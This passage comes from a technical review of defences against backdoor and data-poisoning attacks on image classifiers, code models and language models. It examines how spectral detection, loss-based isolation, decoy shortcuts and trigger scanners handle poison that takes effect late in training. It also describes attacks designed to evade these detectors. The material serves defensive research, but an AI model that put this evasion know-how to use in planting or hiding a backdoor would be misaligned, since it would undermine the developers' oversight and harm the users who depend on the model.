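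A rougher calculation explains this success. The poison adds variance of ε(1 − ε) × distance² along the line between the two means. Once this added variance exceeds σ², the top direction must lean towards that line. The table compares the distance at which this happens with the distance that guarantees separation.

| Poisoned share of the class | Guaranteed separation | Added variance exceeds σ² |
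|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (500 of 5,500) | 8.1σ | 3.5σ |
| 5% | 11.0σ | 4.6σ |
| 1% | 24.5σ | 10.1σ |
| 0.1% | 77.5σ | 31.6σ |

On either measure, cutting the share of poison to a hundredth raises the required distance about tenfold. Poison made up 0.00016% of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, and at that share even the rougher calculation gives about 790σ. The theory therefore offers no reason to expect the method to work on very rare poison, though it doesn't prove that the method would fail. Pretraining text also has no class labels, so a defender would have to choose which documents to compare with each other.

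### When clean data varies more than the poison

The method can also fail when the clean examples vary widely. In the small example above, suppose the clean points at (0, 1) and (0, −1) move to (0, 5) and (0, −5). The squared vertical coordinates now add up to 50, against 22 for the horizontal ones, so the top direction becomes vertical. The two clean points that moved score 25 each and the poisoned example scores 0, so the defender removes those two clean points and keeps the poisoned one.

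In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested the original spectral detection method against a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. The backdoor began to work with about 64 poisoned images. Between 64 and 256, the method failed, removing clean images instead and leaving the retrained network more vulnerable than one with no defence. With 512 or more poisoned images, it removed the backdoor completely.

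They solve this by whitening the representations, which means rescaling them so that the clean data varies equally in every direction. In the altered example, whitening restores the original arrangement at a larger scale, and the poisoned point again gets the highest score. A defender does not know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the clean data's average and spread with robust statistics, which a small share of bad data cannot shift far. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains why ordinary estimates would not work. Whitening with the spread of the combined data makes all directions equivalent, including the one that separates the poison, so the choice of top direction becomes random.

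SPECTRE also scores examples along several directions at once. In one test with 500 poisoned images, using only the top direction after whitening left 118 of them in the data, while the combined score left none. Against the single-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed the backdoor with every amount of poison tested. It depends on first reducing the representations to a suitable number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 clean images per class, too few to estimate the spread in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional representation. They warn that a moderate choice of 60 dimensions can fail completely.

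### Poison designed to blend in

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested the original method on poisoned images that have correct labels and no visible trigger. Their attacker knows which pretrained network the victim will fine-tune. With the trigger present, the fine-tuned classifiers' accuracy on one of their two classes fell to 43.7% on average, compared with 98.7% for clean classifiers. The poisoned class contained 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the method flagged 135 of the 900. It missed every poisoned image for eight of the ten pairs of classes, and found 55 for another pair and 8 for the last.

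A random choice of 135 images would have included about 15 poisoned ones, so in most pairs spectral detection did worse than chance, even though Saha and colleagues had specified which class to search. They attribute the failure to the small separation between the poisoned and clean images. Running the test later in fine-tuning would not have helped, because fine-tuning changed only the network's last layer and the representations feeding into that layer were the same at every checkpoint.

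Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed attacks to evade this kind of detection, assuming the attacker can only supply data. Some of the added images contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image. This brings the representations of poisoned images closer to those of clean ones.

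Qi and colleagues also tested activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It divides each class's representations into clusters and removes a cluster that looks like poison. The table shows the share of 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each defence removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Original spectral method | SPECTRE | Activation clustering |
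|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended image | 89.0% | 53.8% | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adaptive blended image | 76.5% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

After filtering and retraining, the two adaptive attacks still succeeded at least 62% of the time. Against another attack, whose trigger works only on images from one class, the original method removed 62.9% of the poison, but the success rate stayed at 96.4%. The method also has no built-in test for whether a dataset is clean. When Qi and colleagues applied it to data without any poison, it discarded 15% of the images.

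These results challenge the latent separability assumption, which holds that poisoned and clean examples always form separate groups. Tran and colleagues had argued that spectral signatures are a barrier to any attacker who wants to stay undetected. Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade existing detectors, but they did not show that poison can leave no trace. Their attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images. Even with 150, they could still see a difference between the two groups when they drew the best dividing line using knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a defender does not have.

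This matters for late onset because a poison that a network learns slowly probably lacks a simple trigger rule. A simple rule is also not enough to learn the adaptive poisons, and the detectors mostly missed those even in finished networks. Some late poisons might therefore escape detection both before and after onset. Qi and colleagues do not report when in training their backdoors began to work, so their results do not establish whether hard-to-detect poisons also tend to be slow.

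### Different settings for different poisons

Spectral detection can also miss poisoned examples in programming data. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors using variable names that changed from one program to the next. The spectral method detected only 1.42% of the poisoned examples for code summarisation and 29.81% for function naming. When every poisoned program contained the same extra piece of code, it detected 94.71% and 89.45%, respectively.

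Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, suspected that researchers were using spectral signature detection with poor settings. They tried 28 combinations of settings against three kinds of trigger, each at three poisoning rates. In five of the nine cases, the attack succeeded less often with another combination than with the usual one. (They count six, but in one of these both combinations reduced the success rate to zero.) The largest improvement was for a trigger made of varied pieces of unused code, at a 5% poisoning rate. After filtering, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with the usual settings and 4.29% of the time with the best ones.

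The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. With 1% poison, using ten or more directions reduced the average success rate to 10.8%, while one to three left it at 97.8%. With 5% or 10% poison, fewer directions worked slightly better on average, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

Le and colleagues also question whether changing variable names makes an attack more dangerous. With 5% poison and the best settings, the attack with changing names never succeeded after filtering, while the attack that always used the same code succeeded 28.07% of the time. They suggest that a varied trigger is harder for the model to learn from the few poisoned examples that remain. An attack that is hard to detect can therefore still fail if the filter removes enough of its poisoned examples.

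A real defender could not easily choose these settings, because Le and colleagues selected the best ones after seeing how each attack performed. They recommend comparing settings by the share of the remaining examples that are clean, but calculating this requires knowing which examples are poisoned. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, the improved settings halved the attack success rate for two kinds of trigger at 1% poison but left it at 100% for the third.

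### Before and after the network learns the trigger

When poisoned data takes effect late in training, the network can go from not yet having fitted the poisoned examples, to memorising them, to learning the trigger as a general rule. Spectral detection would probably give different results at each stage.

Until the network fits the poisoned examples, training has probably done little to amplify the trigger, so spectral detection may not find it. Mislabelled poison could still stand out because of its wrong labels. Suppose the network classifies clean images well but has not yet fitted altered aeroplanes labelled as birds. It would represent them much like other aeroplanes, and several hundred of them could form a visible group within the bird class. This is less likely to work if the poisoned images come from many different classes, because they would not share one direction. It would not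 work for clean-label poison, because those labels are correct.

Memorisation could make the poison harder to find. Suppose 250 poisoned images, 5% of a class, each move 20σ away from the clean average. If they all move in the same direction, their mean also moves 20σ, well past the 11σ that guarantees separation. If each moves in its own unrelated direction, the movements mostly cancel, and the mean moves only about 20σ/√250, or 1.3σ. A network that has learned each image separately could produce something closer to the second pattern. The poisoned images all have to move towards the planted class, but this would not set them apart, because the clean images in that class are already there.

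Once the network has learned the trigger as a general rule, the poisoned images are more likely to share a direction, and spectral detection has had its best results in this state. Even then, it seems to miss more poisoned images when the backdoor is weaker. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, an attack that succeeded 74.2% of the time left 57 of its 250 poisoned images undetected, and one that succeeded 83.3% of the time left 24. Attacks that succeeded more than 98% of the time usually left none. The 57 remaining images were too few to restore the backdoor after retraining. The attack then succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% on a clean network.

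The single-pixel results in *SPECTRE* follow the same pattern. With 125 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 63% of the time, and the original method missed them. A half-formed backdoor at an early checkpoint might escape detection in the same way. But these comparisons are between finished networks that differ in trigger or amount of poison, and an early checkpoint may not resemble a finished network with a weak backdoor.

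### Internal changes before visible behaviour

If a model's representations change before its behaviour does, a detector could find the poison while the backdoor is still dormant. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, reports that this happens in models that reason through internal vectors instead of written steps. The attacker in this study controls the whole training process, not just the data. The models include a version of GPT-2, a small language model, trained to answer true-or-false logic questions.

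The measurements over time do not support the claim. At the first epoch Parekh reports, the attack already succeeded 96.5% of the time. The representations of triggered inputs then generally became more tightly clustered, while the success rate fell to 81.0% at epoch 9 and rose to 99.0% by epoch 19. Internal representations and behaviour did not change together, but the table contains no checkpoint at which the representations had changed and the behaviour had not.

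A model trained with 1% poison, whose backdoor worked 63% of the time, gives better evidence. Parekh measured how far the trigger pushed the model's internal state towards the wrong answer, and all 200 triggered inputs passed the threshold for a substantial change. The model still answered 74 of them correctly, so the trigger changed the internal state on more inputs than it changed the answer. However, only 111 of 200 inputs passed the same threshold in a model whose backdoor always worked, so the measure is not a reliable guide to behaviour.

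Parekh also tried a spectral test on models with different amounts of poison. The score is the chance that a triggered input ranks above a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.852 for the model with 63% attack success and 0.992 for one with 99.5%, but only 0.587 for one with 100%. Parekh attributes the low score to the top direction in that model reflecting the ordinary difference between true and false answers. On a task with more possible answers, the score was 0.931 even for a backdoor that always worked.

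A backdoor might therefore become easier to detect as it forms and then harder again, which would make a single test at the end of training a poor choice. But these were separate models with different poisoning rates, not checkpoints from one run. The test also compared inputs with and without the trigger, so to use it, someone would have to guess the trigger or have examples of it.

A mathematical result in the same Parekh study applies to models with a linear output layer. If the backdoor works at least some of the time and the model answers some clean inputs correctly, some direction separates at least one triggered input from at least one clean one. The result does not cover a dormant backdoor with a success rate of zero. Separating a single pair is also a very weak guarantee, although in the experiments a classifier that knew which inputs had the trigger separated the two groups perfectly.

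Clarke and colleagues found a clearer case of internal change without the behaviour. They measured a small internal shift towards German in a model trained only on poisoned number lists, but more training on those lists did not produce the backdoor. An early internal change may therefore indicate a risk without showing that the behaviour will appear.

### Filtering during training

Some defences from federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without sharing their data, already apply these methods during training. The 2022 work on robust whitening, also published as *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, describes a defence that keeps two models. One trains continually on everyone's data. The other, called the shadow model, is retrained from scratch in each iteration, using only data from participants that a filter such as SPECTRE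 classifies as honest. Its training stops early to protect further against backdoors.

Early stopping helps only if the model learns the main task before it learns any poison the filter missed. A late-onset poison meets this condition, so the shadow model might avoid it even if the filter did not detect it. If the model learns the poison quickly, the defense would depend much more on the filter. This is an inference from the design and was not measured for late-onset poisons.

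*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) combines the spectral method with activation clustering. Each participant uses both to pick out suspicious examples during training, because some unusual patterns do not stand out along the top spectral direction. The defence then uses the results to remove the backdoor after training ends. It reduced attack success to as little as 3.88%, but that figure measures the whole process, including removal, so it does not show how early the two detectors found the poison.

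None of these studies tracked spectral detection across the checkpoints of a single run in which the attack took effect late. A direct test would apply the same filter to every checkpoint and record the share of poisoned examples removed and the attack success rate. The poison could count as detectable while dormant if the filter found it before the success rate began to rise. It would also need a control network trained only on clean data. If that network's representations separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones, the filter would be detecting wrong labels or unusual images rather than early learning of the trigger.

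## When defences should look

Most defences act at a single stage, either before training, in the first epochs, or after training. Late onset wouldn't affect a filter that checks the data before training, but a method that looks for the examples a model learns fastest could miss poisoned examples that the model learns slowly. No published experiment appears to have tested these defences against a confirmed late-onset backdoor, so most conclusions here about timing are inferred from how each method works.

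### Filtering data before training

If a developer removes the poison before training, its timing no longer matters, but the poison can be hard to recognise. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that leaves very few signs in the fine-tuning data. A model told to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan, writes answers to a set of instructions, and filters then remove any answers that hint at the target. The remaining data seems only to teach a model to be concise. One typical example pairs the question of what an API is with the answer "A software intermediary."

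Models trained on this data still acquired the preference, though unevenly. Qwen3-14B showed a preference for Reagan in 96% of tests, Llama-3.1-8B in 74% and Gemma-4-12B in 6%. The same models showed none after training on clean data.

The attack survived all 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tried, some of which had unrealistic advantages. One used a language model that was given the target and a description of how the attack worked. Another rewrote every answer in different words. A third trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison, but its accuracy across five classes was only about 30%, compared with 20% for guessing. A version of the attack that needs a password in the prompt also got past the strongest defences. In the main experiments, though, every example was poisoned, which is hard for spectral detection and similar methods because they look for a minority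 that differs from the rest.

The attack depends on the poison's share of the data, so mixing in data from other suppliers should weaken it. That would not help against Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which depends on the number of poisoned documents. A developer who doesn't know which kind of poison to expect would have to limit both the number of documents from each source and that source's share of the data.

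Searching the data for a suspected trigger can fail too. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes indirect poisoning, in which the trigger never appears in the corpus, so even a developer who later discovered the trigger could not use it to find the poisoned documents.

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining data checks, records of where the data came from (provenance), and audits of the trained model. Provenance could be especially useful against a late effect. If a behaviour first appears near the end of a run, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training without the suspected source. This works only if the developer kept the checkpoint and recorded which data the model had seen by then.

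### Isolating what the model learns first

The defence in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* exploits the speed at which image classifiers learn most backdoors. Simply discarding the examples with the lowest loss does not work well. At epoch 5, some poisoned images still have a high loss, and for some attacks 50 or 100 of them are enough to plant the backdoor. Beyond about epoch 20, many clean images have a low loss as well. The defence therefore widens the gap between the two groups before choosing. In a run of 100 epochs, it works as follows:

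1. **Epochs 1 to 20: hold the loss up.** Training minimises sign(loss − 0.5) × loss for each example. Above 0.5 the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Below 0.5 the sign is negative and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples hover around 0.5, which means the model gives the correct label a probability of about 61%. Poisoned examples fall so quickly that they escape below it.
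2. **After epoch 20: isolate.** The defence marks the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as poisoned.
3. **Epochs 21 to 80: recover accuracy.** The model trains normally on the whole dataset, including the marked examples.
4. **Epochs 81 to 100: unlearn.** Training lowers the loss on the other examples and raises it on the marked ones, which breaks the link between the trigger and the planted label.

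With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by BadNets, all the isolated images were poisoned when the first step was used, but only 26% were without it.

Unlearning matters just as much, because isolating 1% of the data leaves most of the poison in the training set. When *Anti-Backdoor Learning* deleted the isolated images and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Unlearning reduced this to 3.04%. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The strongest remaining attack succeeded 29.81% of the time.

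A poison that the model learns late would probably defeat this defence, though this is inferred, not measured. Such poison would still have a high loss at epoch 20, so the 1% of examples that the defence isolates would be easy clean images. The model would then train on all the poison for another 60 epochs, and the unlearning step would target those clean images. Isolating later might not help, because the first step stops the loss on clean examples from becoming low, and the model might learn the poison only once that loss is low. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* acknowledges that an attacker might design poison to keep a high loss, but says it was unclear how to do this without controlling the training.

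The closest measured evidence comes from *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which tested the defence against three attacks in which some images contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the attacks still succeeded between 95.1% and 99.9% of the time. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated link between trigger and label, which makes the poisoned images harder to fit. They do not report when the model fitted those images, so the result supports the inference but does not confirm it.

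### Refining the first guess

Other methods start from the same low-loss examples but do not rely on them alone. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, begin with the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as a sample of poison and the 20% with the highest loss as a sample of clean data. They then look for channels (groups of internal values) that respond much more strongly to the first sample than to the second. For each channel they calculate

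difference = highest response to the poison sample − (clean average + 3 × clean standard deviation)

The method scores every image in the dataset using the channels with the largest differences, and a clustering program divides the scores into two groups. The images in the lower group join the clean sample, and the process repeats eight times. On CIFAR-10, the method found an average of 99.95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. If 5% of 50,000 images were poisoned, it would miss about one poisoned image and lose about 28 clean ones.

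Late poison could cause a worse error here than in the original method. A poisoned image that the model has not yet fitted has a high loss, so it could end up in the sample of clean data. That sample only grows, so the mistake would remain through all eight rounds. Chen and colleagues ran the first phase for 200 epochs, which gives slow poison more time to become detectable, but that phase also holds the loss near a threshold, which has the drawback described above.

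### Following the whole loss curve

A method that flags examples learned either unusually fast or unusually slowly should cope better. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) train a model for 30 epochs and record the loss at each epoch on every training example and on 250 examples known to be clean. They score each training example by the average distance between its loss curve and the 50 most similar clean curves. They then discard the 40% of examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

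The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two curves. These invented figures show how it works over four epochs, with a single clean curve for comparison:

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Distance from clean curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be clean | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Poison learned quickly | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
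| Poison not yet learned | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.24 |

Low-loss isolation would pick only the quickly learned poison, but the distance also picks out poison that the model has not learned, which scores higher. A developer could therefore remove some late poison before the model fits it.

Alex and colleagues tested seven attacks separately on CIFAR-10 and found that the model learned some of the poisons more slowly than clean data. One attack, which blends random noise into the image, was harder to learn than clean data at a low poisoning rate and easier at a high one. The paper's curves show slow learning, which differs from an effect that appears only late in training.

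Average attack success in these tests was 79.20% without a defence, 81.34% with *Anti-Backdoor Learning* and 4.02% with the loss-curve method. *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, the older defence, did much better in its own paper and also worked there with 1% poison, so a lower poisoning rate cannot fully explain the difference. The loss-curve method was less successful on a set of German traffic signs, where it reduced average attack success only from 74.41% to 32.70%.

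The method also discards a lot of useful data. Removing 40% of CIFAR-10 discarded 20,000 images, most of them clean, and accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.05%. Alex and colleagues warn that the method may discard too many examples from rare classes, and that an informed attacker could adjust the poison until its loss curve resembled a clean one. The method would also miss poison learned through grokking. If a model memorised the poisoned images at a normal pace and learned the trigger as a general rule much later, their loss curves would look ordinary throughout.

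### A decoy for the backdoor

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that does not require identifying the poison. It adds a small second branch to the network, from the input straight to the final classifier. In the first few epochs, this shortcut learns the trigger faster than the main network does, because a simple link needs few layers. Extra terms in the loss then push the two branches to disagree, so the backdoor stays in the shortcut and the main network learns the normal task. After training, the developer deletes the shortcut.

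Zhu and colleagues compared it with earlier defences against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18:

| Defence | Average attack success | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.54% | 94.50% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 28.22% | 83.65% |
| Progressive isolation | 5.31% | 91.25% |
| Decoy shortcut | 0.44% | 93.44% |

Another experiment tested poison designed to be learned slowly. The attacker knows the network's design and adds a faint pattern to each poisoned image, chosen to keep a stand-in model's predictions for that image uncertain. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without a defence and never succeeded with the decoy.

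This probably isn't direct evidence that the defence can handle late learning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the patterns lost their effect when a new model trained on them from different starting weights. If so, the defended model may not have learned the poison slowly. They do not report when that model fitted the poisoned images, so we can't tell whether it did.

Other results suggest that slow poison could weaken this defence. Against two attacks with more complicated triggers, the shortcut needed more epochs to learn the backdoor, and the defence worked only when the shortcut was the right size. One of these attacks succeeded 1.33% of the time with a two-block shortcut, but more than 80% of the time with one or three blocks. If the main network learned the trigger before the shortcut did, the backdoor could end up in the part the developer keeps.

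### Stopping before the backdoor appears

Early stopping means ending a training run before its planned finish, usually because results on validation data have stopped improving. It can prevent a backdoor only if the run ends before the backdoor forms. In the hypothetical run used earlier to define late onset, stopping at epoch 40 would give an attack success rate of 5% instead of 84%.

The same reasoning applies when poison arrives slowly during pretraining. In the earlier example, the model learns the backdoor after seeing 200 of 250 evenly spread poisoned documents. Stopping that run at 75% would end it just before the backdoor appeared and would barely affect the loss. But a developer would have no reason to choose 75% unless they already suspected poison, and even a small improvement in loss can be worth a lot of computing time.

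Stopping training may only postpone the problem. That model would need only about 12 more poisoned documents, which it could encounter if its developer resumed training on the same corpus. Clean data might also be enough to bring out the behaviour, as fine-tuning did with Hu and colleagues' largest agents. In other experiments, clean training weakened a backdoor, so the effect of the next training stage on an unfinished backdoor is hard to predict.

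Early stopping and low-loss isolation partly cover each other's weaknesses. A model has to learn the poison slowly enough for it to escape isolation, but quickly enough for it to take effect before the run stops. An attacker might still avoid both defences with poison that the model learns at the same pace as clean data.

### Testing every checkpoint

A developer who suspects a particular trigger can test it on each checkpoint. With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, a backdoor that persisted would show up within 5% of the run after it first appeared, provided each test used enough inputs. If the model shows the planted behaviour on 2% of triggered inputs, a test with 20 inputs would miss it about 67% of the time, and one with 100 inputs about 13% of the time.

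Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. If each test of a clean model had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, 20 tests would have an 18% chance of producing at least one. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the true figure is probably lower. A clean comparison model would help tell false alarms from real ones.

The delays described earlier suggest testing after each change in the data, at the end of every training stage and perhaps after the learning rate falls. If the number of tests is limited, this schedule may be better than spacing them evenly.

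### Finding poison by confusing the model

Some methods work on a finished model and search for the poisoned examples afterwards. In confusion training, Qi and colleagues deliberately damage what the model knows about the normal task. They start with a model trained on the suspect dataset and keep training it on two kinds of batch at once:

combined loss = (loss on suspect data + (λ − 1) × loss on mislabelled clean data) / λ

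The mislabelled batch comes from a small reserve of clean images, which get new wrong labels at every step. A large λ gives these images most of the weight, so the model stops classifying ordinary images correctly. The wrong labels do not affect the model's response to the trigger, because none of the reserve images contains it. If the model still predicts an image's given label after this training, the image is probably poisoned.

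With 2,000 clean images in reserve, the method found at least 96% of the poisoned images in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, including the three that low-loss isolation had failed to stop. It wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.5% of clean images. Models retrained on the remaining data responded to the trigger less than 5% of the time. With only 250 images in reserve, the method wrongly flagged up to 21.4% of clean images. Of the four network designs tested, two often failed.

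If the starting model has not yet fitted the poison, confusion training would probably miss it, because the model would not predict the planted labels. If the model has memorised the poison, confusion training might find it while the backdoor is still dormant, because it checks whether the model fits each training image, not whether the trigger works on new ones. The method might also flag clean images that the model had memorised individually. Qi and colleagues did not test either case.

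### Recovering the trigger from the weights

Someone who downloads a language model usually has no access to its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the model files. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training data. Given just the marker that opens a user's turn, a model often reproduces whole training examples. The scanner collects 510 outputs from this prompt with different sampling settings, finds the fragments that recur most often, and tests those as possible triggers.

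A working trigger has three effects on the model that the scanner can measure. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would have written without the trigger. The scanner combines these signals into one score and looks for the fragments with the best scores.

The method recovered working triggers from a range of models and backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned copies of one model. The training examples that these outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

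While a backdoor is dormant, the model might already have memorised the poisoned examples and reproduce them, but the trigger would not yet cause the changes that the scanner measures. A developer who reads the recurring fragments as well as the scores might still notice something odd. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied backdoors learned in fine-tuning. Pretraining poison is a harder target, because a model that sees each document once may memorise less. If the trigger never appears in the training data, as in *Winter Soldier*, the developer cannot find it in the training examples that the model reproduces.

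### Continued training on clean data

The simplest repair is to keep training the model on clean data, sometimes after removing part of the network, but results vary widely. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that respond weakly to clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. It left an average attack success rate of 75.07% in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*'s tests on CIFAR-10, but 20.63% in the ResNet-18 tests by Zhu and colleagues, who used a different set of attacks. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it to correct the original. It left averages of 20.40% and 10.31% in the same two sets of tests.

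These repairs started from backdoors that already worked. Clean training might erase what the model has learned of a dormant backdoor, or it might activate the backdoor, as happened with Shin and Park's suppressed backdoors, so a developer needs to test again after the repair. A low attack success rate before the repair would not show that the repair was unnecessary, and a low rate right after it would not guarantee that the next round of fine-tuning is safe.

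### Which defences suit which delay

The table compares these defences across the five kinds of delay described earlier. "Tested" means an experiment covered that kind of delay or something close to it, and "inferred" means the entry follows from how the defence works.

| Defence | Too little poison so far | Learned late | Brought out by a later stage | Waits for a condition in use | Present but not yet measurable |
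|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before training | Inferred: timing makes no difference | Inferred: timing makes no difference | Inferred: timing makes no difference | Tested: failed with a password | Inferred: timing makes no difference |
| Low-loss or progressive isolation | Unknown | Inferred: fails | Unknown | Inferred: works if learned early | Inferred: works if learned early |
| Loss curves | Unknown | Inferred: works if the curve is unusual | Unknown | Inferred: works if the curve is unusual | Inferred: works if the curve is unusual |
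| Decoy shortcut | Unknown | Tested: inconclusive | Unknown | Inferred: works if learned early | Unknown |
| Early stopping | Inferred: helps | Inferred: helps | Inferred: may only postpone it | Inferred: fails if learned early | Inferred: fails if learned early |
| Repeated tests with the trigger | Tested: works after onset | Inferred: works after onset | Tested: works after the later stage | Inferred: works if the test meets the condition | Inferred: fails until the model gains the ability |
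| Confusion training | Unknown | Inferred: works once the model fits the poison | Unknown | Inferred: works | Unknown |
| Trigger reconstruction | Inferred: works after onset | Inferred: works after onset | Unknown | Tested: works for fixed phrases | Unknown |
| Continued clean training | Inferred: helps | Unknown | Tested: can bring it out | Tested: failed in *Sleeper Agents* | Inferred: can reveal it |

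Checking once takes little time with some of these methods. The isolation step in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* took about 230 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 40 minutes for the whole run. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, training with the decoy shortcut took 27% longer than normal training, while other defences took between 2 and 13 times as long as normal. But scanning 20 checkpoints for triggers would require generating 10,200 outputs before testing any candidates.

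Repeated filtering also discards clean data. If a filter wrongly removed 2% of the remaining clean examples at each of five stages, nearly 10% would be gone by the end.

Using a small model to clean a large model's training data can save compute. Qi and colleagues used a network with 11 million parameters to clean poisoned versions of ImageNet, then trained a network with about 150 million on what remained. The attacks never succeeded on the larger network, and its accuracy was about the same as after training on clean data. This shortcut is riskier for a late-onset poison, because the small model might not learn the poison at the same point in training as the large one, or at all.
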